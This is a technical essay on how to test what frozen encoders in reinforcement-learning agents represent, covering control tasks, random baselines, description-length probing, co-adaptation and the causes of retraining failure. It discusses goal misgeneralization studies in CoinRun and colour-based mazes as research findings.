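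The control therefore has to come from the same game and training set-up. A score of 18 in Pong is almost no evidence about what a frozen encoder has learned, but a score near 298 in Breakout with repeats would be good evidence that the encoder had learned something useful. Norton's trained agents aren't quite the right comparison, because their encoders and heads learned together, whereas a behaviour test uses a fresh head.

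Freeway shows why a very simple baseline is also worth running. An agent that always presses "up" gets about 65 per cent of the best possible score without looking at the traffic. One of Norton's frozen agents scored 21.1 with no active units in either fully connected layer, so its constants alone determined its moves. From the score alone, an experimenter might have concluded that the encoder helped.

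### What the simplest controls rule out

A head trained on the raw observation shows whether the label was already easy to predict without the frozen layers. With this control, the evidence for subgoals in the Craftax agent disappeared. The control is a weak test for images, though, because a linear head on pixels can't recognise a ball that appears in different places. If a head on the frozen layers does better, those layers did something useful, but any stack of convolutions might do the same.

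The random-encoder control is stricter. It keeps the architecture, the head and the data, and removes only the encoder's training. If the trained encoder still scores higher, neither the head nor the architecture can explain the difference. The control needs several random encoders because they vary a great deal, and a single failure could easily be bad luck. Norton tried two ways of setting the policy head's initial weights. About a quarter of the random encoders learned Pong with each method, but none learned with both.

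Even a fair random-encoder control can hide real differences. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained heads to label words by part of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model. A linear head on ELMo's second layer labelled 96.6 per cent of words correctly, compared with 96.3 per cent for one on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the two heads reached these similar scores in different ways, and that the head on the untrained network was mostly recognising individual words and recalling their usual labels. If so, the small gap may understate what training added.

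### Labels that only the head can learn

Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to test this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45, and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo's training could not have taught it these labels, so a head can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, a head that memorises well also scores well on new text. Hewitt and Liang defined a head's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels.

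| Head on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large head scored 0.1 points higher but could memorise much more. Cutting it to ten hidden units barely lowered its accuracy on the real labels. Stronger weight penalties and fewer training sentences could also raise selectivity, but dropout, the usual way of restraining such heads, mostly didn't. On the harder task of finding which word each word in a sentence depends on, the head with one hidden layer scored 93.0 per cent on the random version and 92.3 per cent on the real one.

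The two networks also differed in selectivity, although their accuracy was similar. The linear head's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, which fits the suspicion that the untrained features make it easier for the head to look words up.

An agent has no vocabulary to attach random labels to, so the researcher has to attach them to something else that recurs across episodes. In a maze task, the researcher could assign each square a random move and keep it the same in every maze. A head that does well on these labels can identify the mouse's square and look up an answer, so its success at predicting the agent's real moves might come from the same kind of lookup. Shuffling labels frame by frame would be a much weaker control, because no head could predict those labels better than chance on new episodes.

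Two recent papers adapt the idea to data with a time order. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes moving whole sequences of labels from one example to another, so that the control labels keep their normal pattern over time. Heads trained on these control labels scored no better than position alone allows, about 50 per cent on one task where heads trained on the real labels were almost always right. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines heads that predict whether a language model will succeed. Such a head could do well by recognising how far along the model is, so the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 heads in their main analysis beat this control. Shuffling labels in the same way within each time step of a game would suit most agents.

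A control task can also change which layer a sweep selects. In one recent experiment, researchers gave a small language model records of login sessions and trained linear heads to predict whether the account was logged in, locked or in one of four other states. Accuracy was highest at the fourth layer. But heads on the early layers also did well on random labels that depended only on how the record was worded, so they used the eighteenth layer for the rest of their analysis.

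Pimentel and colleagues criticised selectivity because control tasks are nothing like the real ones. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible head memorises each word's label and guesses the most common label for any word it hasn't seen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that only the head can be responsible for a control score. Replacing a trained language model with a random one substantially lowered control-task accuracy for all three methods in the paper. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, by contrast, control accuracy was higher on the untrained network than on ELMo. In both cases, the score depends on the features as well as the head. Low selectivity can therefore occur because a layer makes words, squares or time steps easy to identify, and not only because the head is too large.

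### Measuring the effort as well as the result

Accuracy after training doesn't show how hard the head had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring this in bits. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the features, but only the sender has the labels. They start with no trained head, so the sender transmits the first block of labels at full cost. Both then train the same head on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total cost is:

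L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p(label) is the probability the latest head gives to the right label. The sum runs over the later labels. A head that learns from a few examples saves bits early, so a low total means the label has a simple relation to the features.

Suppose an agent has four possible moves, so an uncompressed label takes two bits, and a researcher has 1,600 frames. The figures below are invented.

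| Frames sent | Head trained on | Bits per label, trained encoder | Bits per label, random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Nothing | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 frames | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 201–400 | 200 frames | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 401–800 | 400 frames | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 frames | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Total cost** | | **660 bits** | **1,430 bits** |

Encoding the labels without any head would take 3,200 bits. After training on all 1,600 frames, both heads might be equally accurate on new episodes, so accuracy would not distinguish the encoders. But the description length is more than twice as large for the random encoder, because its head needed far more examples to find the pattern.

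Voita and Titov found that accuracy can be misleading in tests on ELMo, and that description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels using a layer's output, is more reliable. On ELMo's lowest layer, a head with two hidden layers reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on Hewitt and Liang's random labels and 93.7 per cent on the real ones, but the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. In another test, part-of-speech labels took 192 kilobits with a trained layer and 294 with a random one, although accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Across ten head designs on the lowest layer, accuracy ranked the real and random labels wrongly in eight cases, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

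A second method, which includes the head's own weights in the total and removes units that add more to it than they save, gave similar totals. The heads for real labels kept between 33 and 75 units in each hidden layer, and those for random labels kept between 137 and 481. Needing few examples and needing only a small head therefore both seem to be signs of a simple relation between features and labels.

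Training heads with no, one and two hidden layers on 1, 10 and 100 per cent of the episodes, for both the trained encoder and several random ones, would be more informative than a single score. If the trained encoder scores far higher with small heads and little data, but the gap closes as the heads and data grow, the trained layers have done work that a large head can learn to do. Hewitt and Liang cite an earlier language study with this pattern, in which trained and untrained networks scored almost the same until the researchers cut the heads' training data. Norton found a similar pattern for reward in Pong, where the final scores were close but the agents with random encoders took at least nine times as long to draw level with their opponent.

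### A robot study with several baselines

*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* is a good example of current practice. Its linear heads had to predict a score for each moment of 1,400 recorded attempts. The score was 0 throughout a failed attempt. In a successful one, it was 0.99 raised to the power of the number of steps remaining, so it rose towards 1 at the end. The researchers tested the heads on tasks absent from the training data.

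| Input to the linear head | r² on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Pi0.5, a robot-control policy | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA, a robot-control policy | 0.55 |
| DINOv2, a general image encoder | 0.51 |
| CLIP, a general image encoder | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.39 |
| The robot's own joint and gripper readings | 0.11 |
| Elapsed share of the attempt | 0.03 |
| Which task it is | 0.00 |

The last three rows show that the head can't be relying only on the clock, the task or the position of the arm. But the random projection gets about 70 per cent of the best r², so most of the score doesn't depend on training the frozen layers. The general image encoders, which never learned to control a robot, get most of the rest. That leaves only about 0.04 for anything specific to the robot policies, and their best features on unseen tasks came from the parts that process images. The table is therefore good evidence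 that trained vision helps to predict success, but weak evidence that learning to act does.

When the researchers compared moments from the same task and time step, the head on Pi0.5 picked the one with the higher true score in 94 per cent of 4,605 pairs. Their shuffled control scored 50 per cent, but it adds little because they randomly swapped which moment in each pair counted as the right answer, and any head would then score about 50 per cent. Training a new head on shuffled labels, or giving the random projection the same pairs, would do more to explain the 94 per cent.

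Finally, they used the head to choose actions. The policy proposed 16 short sequences, a simulator tried each one, and the robot carried out the one ranked best. The ranking preferred any sequence that completed the task in the simulator, and otherwise added the simulator's reward to the head's score. On a plate-pushing task, this method succeeded 44.3 per cent of the time, compared with 33.7 per cent for a random choice among the 16 and 26.7 per cent for the policy's usual choice. On a drawer-opening task, it was only two percentage points better than a random choice. Some of the gain must be due to the simulator, and repeating the test without the head's score would show how much.

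On a second benchmark, heads on Pi0.5 had an r² of 0.83 to 0.87 on new attempts at familiar tasks, but between −0.78 and −0.93 on unfamiliar ones, which is far worse than predicting the average. The heads had learned something about each familiar task that didn't carry over to others, so testing on unseen tasks matters.

### Interventions have the same problem

Interventions test what the network does with its activations, and they avoid the question of head size when the researcher swaps whole channels, as Mini and colleagues did. But information is often spread across many channels, and researchers then train an alignment map to find it, which raises the question again. The map transforms a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher resamples some of these, reverses the transformation and runs the rest of the network. If the output changes as it would under a proposed algorithm,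 the researcher concludes that the network implements that algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test can match almost any network with any algorithm if there is no limit on the map. Their theorem assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, every output is reachable from some activations at each layer, the possible inputs can be listed, and the network has room for the algorithm's steps and solves the task. Under these conditions, the map can contain the algorithm itself, like a lookup table, by identifying each input from its activations and sending it to whatever activations produce the desired output.

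Trained maps came close to this in practice. The researchers had language models read sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and name the recipient. With a nonlinear map, they matched their proposed algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which can't do the task. The match broke down when the test sentences used names that weren't in the map's training data. A retrained head likewise needs to be tested on episodes that weren't used to train it.

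Restricting the map to linear functions helped. In the largest model, linear maps improved roughly as the model itself learned the task, while an eight-layer map was near-perfect from the start. But Sutter and colleagues said they could not formally justify preferring linear maps on these grounds, and linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself.

Linear maps can also create a false connection. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed this for grammar and two-digit addition in *Parasite Features*, and the agent with features c and r from the previous section gives a simpler example. That agent moves right when r is positive and ignores c, the coin's direction. Suppose a researcher uses the linear map (c, r) → (c, r − c) on a level where the coin and the end are both to the right, so c = r = 1 and the new coordinates are (1, 0). Replacing the first coordinate with −1, taken from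 a level with the coin on the left, gives (−1, 0). Reversing the map gives c = −1 and r = −1, so the agent turns left. The map carried the change from c to r, which makes it look as if the coin's position controls the agent. Checking for unusual activations wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both final values are normal. Moving the coin would reveal it, because the agent would keep going right.

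### Choosing the size of the head

*Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that researchers have few principled ways to decide how large a head should be, and argues that the choice should depend on the question being asked. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) recommends copying the part of the network that takes the layer as input, as did the earlier argument from usable information. But that is a poor way to decide whether the encoder or the head is responsible for the behaviour. In Norton's agents, it would mean using the same 205,000-weight head that learned Pong from random features.

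To separate the encoder's contribution from the head's, a researcher needs a head that fails on random encoders given the same data and training time. The researcher can find the largest such head before testing it on the trained encoder. If it then succeeds, the difference is due to the encoder's training. In a game as simple as Pong, there may be no such head, because even a linear one predicted an expert's moves well from untrained features. The experiment then can't separate the two contributions, and the researcher needs a label that is harder to predict, such as the Sokoban agent's future route.

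A random encoder is still an imperfect stand-in for one that learned the game but not the goal. A better calibration for the CoinRun agent could use two encoders with known training histories, one from an agent trained with coins in random places and one from an agent trained on levels without coins. The researcher would freeze both and train heads of increasing size on each to reach scattered coins. Heads of some sizes should succeed on the first encoder and fail on the second. The researcher would then train heads of those sizes on the frozen encoder of the agent that runs past the coin. If one learns to reach the coin, that agent's encoder had probably learned to represent it.

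## When a retrained head fails, is information missing or did training fail

Suppose an agent runs past scattered coins, and none of the heads trained on its frozen encoder, large or small, learns to reach them. The encoder may hold no usable information about the coins. The heads may be too weak, like the linear head in the two-row game. The agent's original upper layers may have relied on details of the frozen layers that new layers fail to relearn, a problem called broken co-adaptation. Or reinforcement learning may fail to find good weights that exist.

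### A game that a linear head could have solved

The best-documented failure on good features comes from MSR Jump, a game in which the agent can only move right or jump. Arnold and Sha's agent did worse with a frozen encoder than with one trained from scratch, even though the old and new tasks were almost the same. They made 70 new versions of the game by shifting the obstacle in each of the 70 training versions by two pixels horizontally and vertically. The encoder had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They trained the agent with PPO for 500 rounds of 80 episodes on the original versions, then for another 500 rounds on the new ones, either freezing the old encoder, fine-tuning it, or training a new one from scratch, with five random seeds for each. Fine-tuning the old encoder worked well.

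The frozen features contained the information the agent needed. To play perfectly, it needs to know only its distance from the obstacle. A linear head predicted this distance from the frozen features with a mean squared error of 0.94, or a typical error of just under one pixel. The mean squared error was 0.79 with the fine-tuned features. Linear heads predicted the right move with 100 per cent accuracy from both sets of features.

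A weak policy head can't explain the result either. According to the paper's appendix, the agent's policy and value heads were linear, like the heads in the readout test. Some setting of the policy head's weights therefore plays the game correctly, but PPO did not find it in 500 rounds. This holds even if the readout head partly memorised its frames, because PPO trained on the same 70 versions and could have used the same weights.

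### Features that are readable but hard to learn from

Arnold and Sha looked for the difference in how the encoders arrange frames. For each frame they found the five frames with the most similar features and counted how many required the same move.

| Encoder | Neighbours that require the same move |
|---|---|
| Random | 82.98% |
| Trained, frozen | 91.41% |
| Trained, then fine-tuned | 98.75% |

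About one neighbour in 12 required the other move with the frozen encoder, compared with one in 80 after fine-tuning.

An invented example shows why this could slow learning. A linear head computes a score w · x from the features x, and the agent jumps when the score is positive. If a jump turns out better than expected by an amount A, an update adds roughly ηAx to w, where η is the step size. This changes the score of any other frame x′ by roughly ηA(x · x′). Suppose the agent should jump at x = (1, 0.1) and move right at x′ = (1, −0.1). The weights (0, 1) get both right, so a readout test can reach 100 per cent. But with ηA = 1, an update for the first frame raises its score by 1.01 and the second frame's score by 0.99. An equal update in favour of moving right at the second frame reverses most of the first, leaving net changes of 0.02 and −0.02. With the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the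 same two updates would produce changes of 1 and −1, which are 50 times as large.

Supervised training can work despite slow progress because its labels are exact and it can reuse the same frames thousands of times. In reinforcement learning, the advantage A is noisy, and a single lucky jump changes both scores by about 1, which obscures the 0.02.

Arnold and Sha also rotated the images by up to 12 degrees at random. Predictions of the right move got worse faster with the frozen features than with the fine-tuned ones, as expected if frames that require different moves lie close together. Neither measurement proves that this arrangement caused the failure. They also designed an extra training objective that pushes the agent to give altered copies of a frame the same action probabilities. Adding it to fine-tuning made the agent learn faster, which is somewhat better evidence for that cause.

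### Readout errors that predicted which layers to freeze

Heads on both encoders already predicted the right move perfectly, so it was not a useful label for comparing layers. Arnold and Sha therefore used action values, which estimate how much reward will follow each move, for their layer sweep. They collected 10,000 pairs of states and actions from the fine-tuned agent, compressed each layer's activations to 50 numbers, and fitted a linear head to predict the action values.

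On MSR Jump, the errors for the frozen and fine-tuned encoders were close through all three convolutional layers, but the frozen encoder's error stopped improving at the fully connected layer. On a simulated walking robot, the two errors diverged after the second convolutional layer. Heads on a random encoder did much worse throughout.

They then froze the layers up to each point and fine-tuned the rest. They scored each agent by the area under its reward curve, which reflects both how fast it learned and the reward level it reached. The last layer they could freeze without lowering the score was the one the readout errors had suggested. On MSR Jump, they could freeze all three convolutional layers without lowering the score, but freezing the fully connected layer as well reduced it. On the walking robot, freezing past the second layer reduced the score. Freezing only the first layer also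 reduced it, because the agent learned more slowly.

The method also worked without a fine-tuned agent for comparison. In Habitat, a simulator of real building interiors, they used an encoder trained to classify photographs and froze it up to the layer that best predicted action values. This gave clearly better results than freezing or fine-tuning the whole encoder. When they fine-tuned the whole encoder, the best learning rate was the smallest they tried, one millionth, which left the encoder almost unchanged. They suspect that updates based on reward were too noisy to improve it.

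The sweep does not rule out that the MSR Jump agent may have failed because its value head was too weak, even if its policy head was good enough. PPO scores each move relative to the value head's estimate, so a weak value head would have made every update noisier. Linear heads also predicted values less well from the last frozen layer than from the fine-tuned one. Retraining with a deeper value head and a linear policy head would test this explanation.

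### Layers that trained together

The same failure can occur without any reinforcement learning. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) trained an eight-layer network on about 645,000 photographs in 500 categories. They froze its lower layers, reset the layers above to random weights, and retrained those on the same photographs. The original upper layers had the same architecture and had classified 62.5 per cent of test images correctly from the same features, so the information was there and the new head was large enough to use it.

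Freezing the first one or two layers did not reduce accuracy. Freezing three to six layers did, with the largest drops at four and five, while freezing seven left accuracy close to its original level. There was no drop when the lower layers kept training too. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that units in neighbouring layers had come to depend on each other in ways that gradient descent could find when it trained the layers together, but not when one side was frozen. The problem fades near the top of the network because there is less to relearn.

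In a layer sweep scored by a behaviour test, the score could dip in the middle of the network because of where the researcher made the cut, regardless of what the layers contain. Researchers can check for this by running the same sweep on the original task and comparing the scores. Yosinski and colleagues used this control when they moved frozen layers to 500 other categories. They found that lost co-adaptation caused most of the drop in performance at layers three to five, while features specialised for the old categories caused most of it at layers six and seven. Each network took nine and a half days to train, so they had few runs per layer.

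Later work gives only indirect evidence on how common the problem is. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) trained an image classifier on one task and then another, froze the lower layers as the second task had left them, and retrained the upper layers on the first task. Retraining just the last couple of layers recovered nearly all of the lost performance. But those layers started from weights that had already solved the first task, and Yosinski and colleagues had also found little trouble near the top. When Zhang and colleagues reset layers jointly, some of the resets did limited damage, which suggests that layers depend less on each other in some networks. But Zhang's team did not retrain the layers afterwards, so this isn't a direct test either.

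In agents, a trained head depends on the encoder it was trained with. *R3L* (2024) reports that joining one agent's encoder to another's action-choosing layers doesn't work, even if the two agents differ only in their random seed. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) describes a fitted transformation between the two sets of features that lets such parts work together. A new head should usually be able to learn such a transformation, so this mismatch is a milder problem than the one in the image classifier.

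For agents, the closest equivalent of the same-task control is in Tyo and Lipton's *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?* (2020). They used a five-layer network trained with Rainbow, a method that learns the value of each action instead of a separate policy. After training an agent on an Atari game, they froze the first four layers and relearned only the linear output layer on the same game. A good output layer for those frozen features must exist, because the trained agent had one.

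In Krull, the new head learned faster than the original agent and reached a higher score. In Berzerk, it did no better than training from scratch. In River Raid, it never learned a useful policy. Co-adaptation is an unlikely cause of the River Raid failure, because image classifiers could relearn their top layer with almost no loss of performance. Training the head from reward is a more likely cause, though Tyo and Lipton had only three runs per setting.

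A network with a new output layer can also do badly when nothing is frozen. In *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, Sabatelli and Geurts (2021) replaced the last layer of networks trained on one Atari game, then trained the whole network on another. With one of their two learning methods, agents pretrained on any of nine other games learned Pong worse than agents trained from scratch. Transfer also depended on direction. Pretraining on Boxing helped with Fishing Derby, but the reverse did much harm. Poor transfer to a different game is therefore weak evidence about what any particular layer contains.

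### What changes when a head learns from reward

Supervised training gives a head the same frames however bad its current predictions are, along with the right answer for each one. When a head learns from reward, the frames it trains on depend on its own actions, and the reward measures only how well the agent did.

A fresh head starts by acting almost at random. In CoinRun it would mostly see the beginnings of levels, although the frozen encoder was trained on data from an agent that could finish them. It may also go to places that the old agent avoided, where the features can be poor. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* gives a minimal example in which an encoder has to fit three features into two dimensions and the agent chooses between two branches. If the agent always takes the first branch, it never needs features 1 and 2 together, and the best encoder for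 its own data gives them the same direction. On the second branch they sometimes occur together, and then no head can separate them. With this encoder, the second branch returns −0.5 and the first returns 0. If the encoder adapted to the second branch, that branch would return 0.5.

Information is missing in this case, but only in situations the old agent avoided. A readout test on recordings of its play would miss the problem, so the recordings should include frames that the retrained agent visits. In the same paper's experiments with PPO, giving agents access to neglected training states raised their returns even when the encoder was frozen. Starting some episodes of a behaviour test from the middle or end of a level might help in the same way.

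Keeping the old head's weights instead of resetting them doesn't fully avoid the problem. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) reports that agents quickly forget how to act in parts of a game that they don't meet early in the new training. A head can also fit little beyond the states the agent has visited. Two of Norton's Breakout agents with frozen random encoders fell from over 300 points to about 26 when the game began to repeat some of their moves, probably because this took them into unfamiliar positions.

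Exploration can fail even with perfect features. Suppose a game has 20 steps with two choices at each, only one sequence of choices earns a reward, and the features show which step the agent is on. A linear head can represent the right sequence exactly, and a single demonstration is enough to teach it. But an agent that chooses at random finds the sequence only about once in a million (2²⁰) attempts. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) proves more generally that, even with good features, learning from reward can take exponentially more experience than supervised learning or imitation. Similarly, the robot-control heads in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* rank actions that the policy proposes, so even a head that ranks well can help only if some of those actions lead to different outcomes.

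The feedback is noisy too. A reward at the end of a level makes every earlier move look good, including the bad ones, and a new value head starts with poor estimates for judging them. In *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how unreliable the outcome can be by training small heads on 14 frozen image encoders for simulated robot tasks. They ran the reinforcement-learning experiment on eight of these tasks with six random seeds, then repeated it with six others. Most encoders' success rates differed substantially between the two sets of seeds, one by about 25 percentage points. An encoder that ranked second to last in one simulator was among the best in another.

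Training the same kind of head by imitation gave steadier results. In a simulated kitchen, imitating agents also tended to succeed more often when a linear head could predict the state of the scene more accurately from their encoder, with a correlation of −0.78 between readout error and success. *The Unsurprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control* (2022) likewise reports that imitation using frozen encoders trained on unrelated images can match imitation using the true state of the scene.

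When reward training fails, training the same head on the same features to imitate demonstrations is a useful check, because the head still has to control the agent but doesn't have to discover the right moves. If imitation succeeds, the features contain the necessary information and the head is strong enough to use it. If imitation also fails, the cause is less clear, because small errors can carry the agent into states that the demonstrations never covered.

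### A reward that fits two goals

Even if retraining brings back the old goal, that doesn't show that the frozen layers stored it. A new head trained on the original CoinRun levels may learn to run to the end regardless of what those layers contain.

The earlier agent has one feature for the coin's direction, c, and one for the direction of the end of the level, r. A new linear head computes w₁c + w₂r and moves right when the result is positive. In the original levels c always equals r, so every update changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount and leaves their difference unchanged. If the random starting weights are 0.3 and −0.2, training might raise them to 1.75 and 1.25. When the coin and the end later lie in opposite directions, this head goes to the coin. If the starting weights are swapped, the head goes to the end instead, even though the features, training levels and rewards are the same.

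The encoder can bias which goal the retrained head learns. If the feature for the end of the level is three times as large as the one for the coin, each update changes its weight three times as much. That weight is then multiplied by the larger feature, so its contribution to the score grows nine times as fast. An encoder trained on the old goal may therefore lead the head to relearn that goal, even though the encoder represents the coin well.

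Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the seed alone can matter. They began with the agent that had learned to reach a yellow line and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. In the original mazes, shrinking the agent's image had hidden lines about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time, so the preference may have come partly from what the agent could see. They built simpler five-by-five mazes where both objects were always visible. This cut training from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, and they trained more than 1,000 agents.

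In the first experiment, 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line. They differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. Each agent was tested on the same 1,000 new levels. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. Given the gem and a green line, many of the same agents went for the line and others for the gem, mostly without navigating any worse.

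This is probably because images reach the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can find a yellow line through either channel, and training favours neither. An agent that uses the green channel will later tend to go towards a green line, which looks like a preference for shape. The researchers trained another 100 agents in mazes with black backgrounds. These split roughly evenly between preferring red and green lines, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between those lines explained 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line.

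Other results don't fit this account. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape. Agents trained on a red line against black had only one channel to use, yet they split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain this split. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

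These seeds affected the whole network, so heads retrained on a single frozen encoder may vary less. Even so, one retrained head is too few, and even three would all agree a quarter of the time by chance if both goals were equally likely. A better experiment would be to freeze several encoders from agents that differ only in their seed, and train several heads on each. If heads on the same encoder agree but heads on different encoders don't, the encoder largely determines the goal. If heads on the same encoder disagree, the choice of goal arises during retraining.

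To find out whether the encoder can support the intended goal, the researcher has to retrain on levels where the two goals separate.

### Telling the explanations apart

For the CoinRun agent, a full test would compare heads of different depths on trained and random encoders, training each head once with the right moves as labels and once from reward. A planning program could supply the right moves on levels with scattered coins.

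If the head learns by supervision but not from reward, the researcher can take the supervised head and continue training it with reward. If the agent keeps playing well, the earlier reward training probably failed because it didn't find the solution. If the agent gets worse, the updates are probably too noisy or the value estimates too poor.

In the table, each cell shows whether heads with 0, 1 and 2 hidden layers succeed, in that order.

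| Supervised, trained encoder | Supervised, random encoder | Reward, trained encoder | Reward, random encoder | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | no, no, no | yes, yes, yes | no, no, no | Training the encoder put the behaviour within reach of a linear head. |
| no, yes, yes | no, no, no | no, yes, yes | no, no, no | The information is there, but a linear head is too weak to use it. |
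| yes, yes, yes | no, no, no | no, no, no | no, no, no | The features are adequate and reward training failed. Arnold and Sha found this with linear heads. |
| yes, yes, yes | no, no, no | no, yes, yes | no, no, no | A linear policy would work, but learning it from reward takes a deeper head, perhaps to estimate values. |
| yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes | no, yes, yes | The deeper heads can learn the task themselves, so their success says little about the encoder's training. |
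| no, no, no | no, yes, yes | no, no, no | no, yes, yes | Training the encoder removed information that random layers keep, or made it much harder to read. |
| yes, no, no | no, no, no | yes, no, no | no, no, no | The deeper heads overfitted or got stuck, and need more data or different settings. |
| no, no, no | no, no, no | yes, yes, yes | no, no, no | The labels or recordings are unsuitable, or the agent earns its reward in some other way. |
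| no, no, no | no, no, no | no, no, no | no, no, no | Information may be missing, or every head may be too weak. If the agent's own upper layers do the task with the same architecture as a failed head, the cause is broken co-adaptation or poor training. |

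## What recovery under fine-tuning shows about what the network kept

When no new head works on a frozen encoder, a researcher can unfreeze the encoder and fine-tune the whole network. If the behaviour then comes back quickly, some researchers infer that the network had kept the underlying structure in a form the head couldn't use. Others answer that fine-tuning can rebuild the structure from features that happened to be useful.

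The two-row game shows how little fine-tuning may need to add to an encoder for performance to recover. A linear head on the agent's row a and the goal's row b does no better than chance, because it can't compare them. Suppose the encoder's last two ReLU units compute max(0, a + 0 × b) and max(0, 0 × a + b), which equal a and b. If fine-tuning changes the two zero weights to −1, the units compute max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), and a linear head can play perfectly. This encoder had never compared the rows before fine-tuning. An encoder that had already compared them, but stored the result in a form no linear head could use, might recover just as fast.

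### Retraining cost as a share of training cost

"Quickly" needs a measure. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, wanted to know whether two parties could share control of a network by each holding some of its layers. That works only if neither party can cheaply retrain the part it lacks. They reset one layer of a trained network and counted the steps it took to regain its performance:

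completion ratio at α = retraining steps to reach level α ÷ original training steps to reach level α

Level 0 is the untrained network's performance, and level 1 is the best performance reached in the original training. The definition uses the fastest retraining method available. Since training from scratch is always available, the ratio can't exceed 1, and a ratio of 1 means the surviving layers made retraining no faster than training from scratch.

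Suppose an untrained agent scores 0 and the trained one scores 20. The original training reached 16 points after 10 million steps and 20 points after 40 million. With one layer reset, the agent gets back to 16 points after 6 million steps and to 20 after 12 million. The ratio of retraining steps to original steps is 6/10 = 0.6 at level 0.8 and 12/40 = 0.3 at level 1. The ratio is lower for full recovery because the original agent took 30 million steps to gain its last four points.

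Martic and colleagues tested three agents. A3C, which has a policy head and a value head, learned each Atari game separately for 50 million steps. Rainbow also played Atari, and it keeps learning from a replay buffer that stores its last million moves. IMPALA was a single agent trained for a billion steps on 28 levels of a three-dimensional simulator. The table gives average ratios for full recovery.

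| Agent | Layer reset | All layers free | Other layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | First convolution | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| A3C | Second convolution | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| A3C | Third convolution | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| A3C | Fully connected layer | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| A3C | Policy head | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| A3C | Value head | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Rainbow, buffer kept | First convolution | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Rainbow, buffer kept | Second convolution | 0.38 | 0.66 |
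| Rainbow, buffer kept | Third convolution | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Rainbow, buffer emptied | First convolution | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Rainbow, buffer emptied | Second convolution | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Rainbow, buffer emptied | Third convolution | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| IMPALA | Convolution, first section | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| IMPALA | Convolution, second section | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| IMPALA | Convolution, third section | 0.48 | 0.50 |
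| IMPALA | Fully connected layer | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| IMPALA | Recurrent layer | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In A3C, lower layers took more training to replace. The first convolution has less than 1 per cent of the weights but took the most, while the fully connected layer has 93 per cent and took about a third of the original training. The ratio of retraining to original training therefore doesn't measure how much a layer stores. Martic and colleagues suggest that resetting a low layer makes the layers above it useless for a while, because they receive meaningless features. If those layers are free to change, the early updates may also damage them. That would explain why A3C's first two convolutions took less training to replace when the other layers were frozen. The paper's main text describes the opposite pattern, but its detailed figures show this one. The IMPALA results vary too much between runs to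 rank its layers.

The A3C results also show that slow recovery is weak evidence of missing structure. When the first convolution was reset and all layers were free to train, the agent needed at least as much training to reach 80 per cent of its original performance as it would have from scratch, even though every other layer started with trained weights.

Image classifiers needed less retraining than Rainbow with an empty buffer. Recovering 80 per cent of their original performance took 8 to 23 per cent of the original training for AlexNet, an eight-layer network, and 2 to 9 per cent for ResNet-50, compared with 59 to 66 per cent for Rainbow. Martic and colleagues suggest that an agent with a reset layer plays badly, so it has to learn to reach the useful parts of the game again. The Rainbow results support this explanation, since every layer needed much less retraining when the agent kept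 a buffer filled by its trained self.

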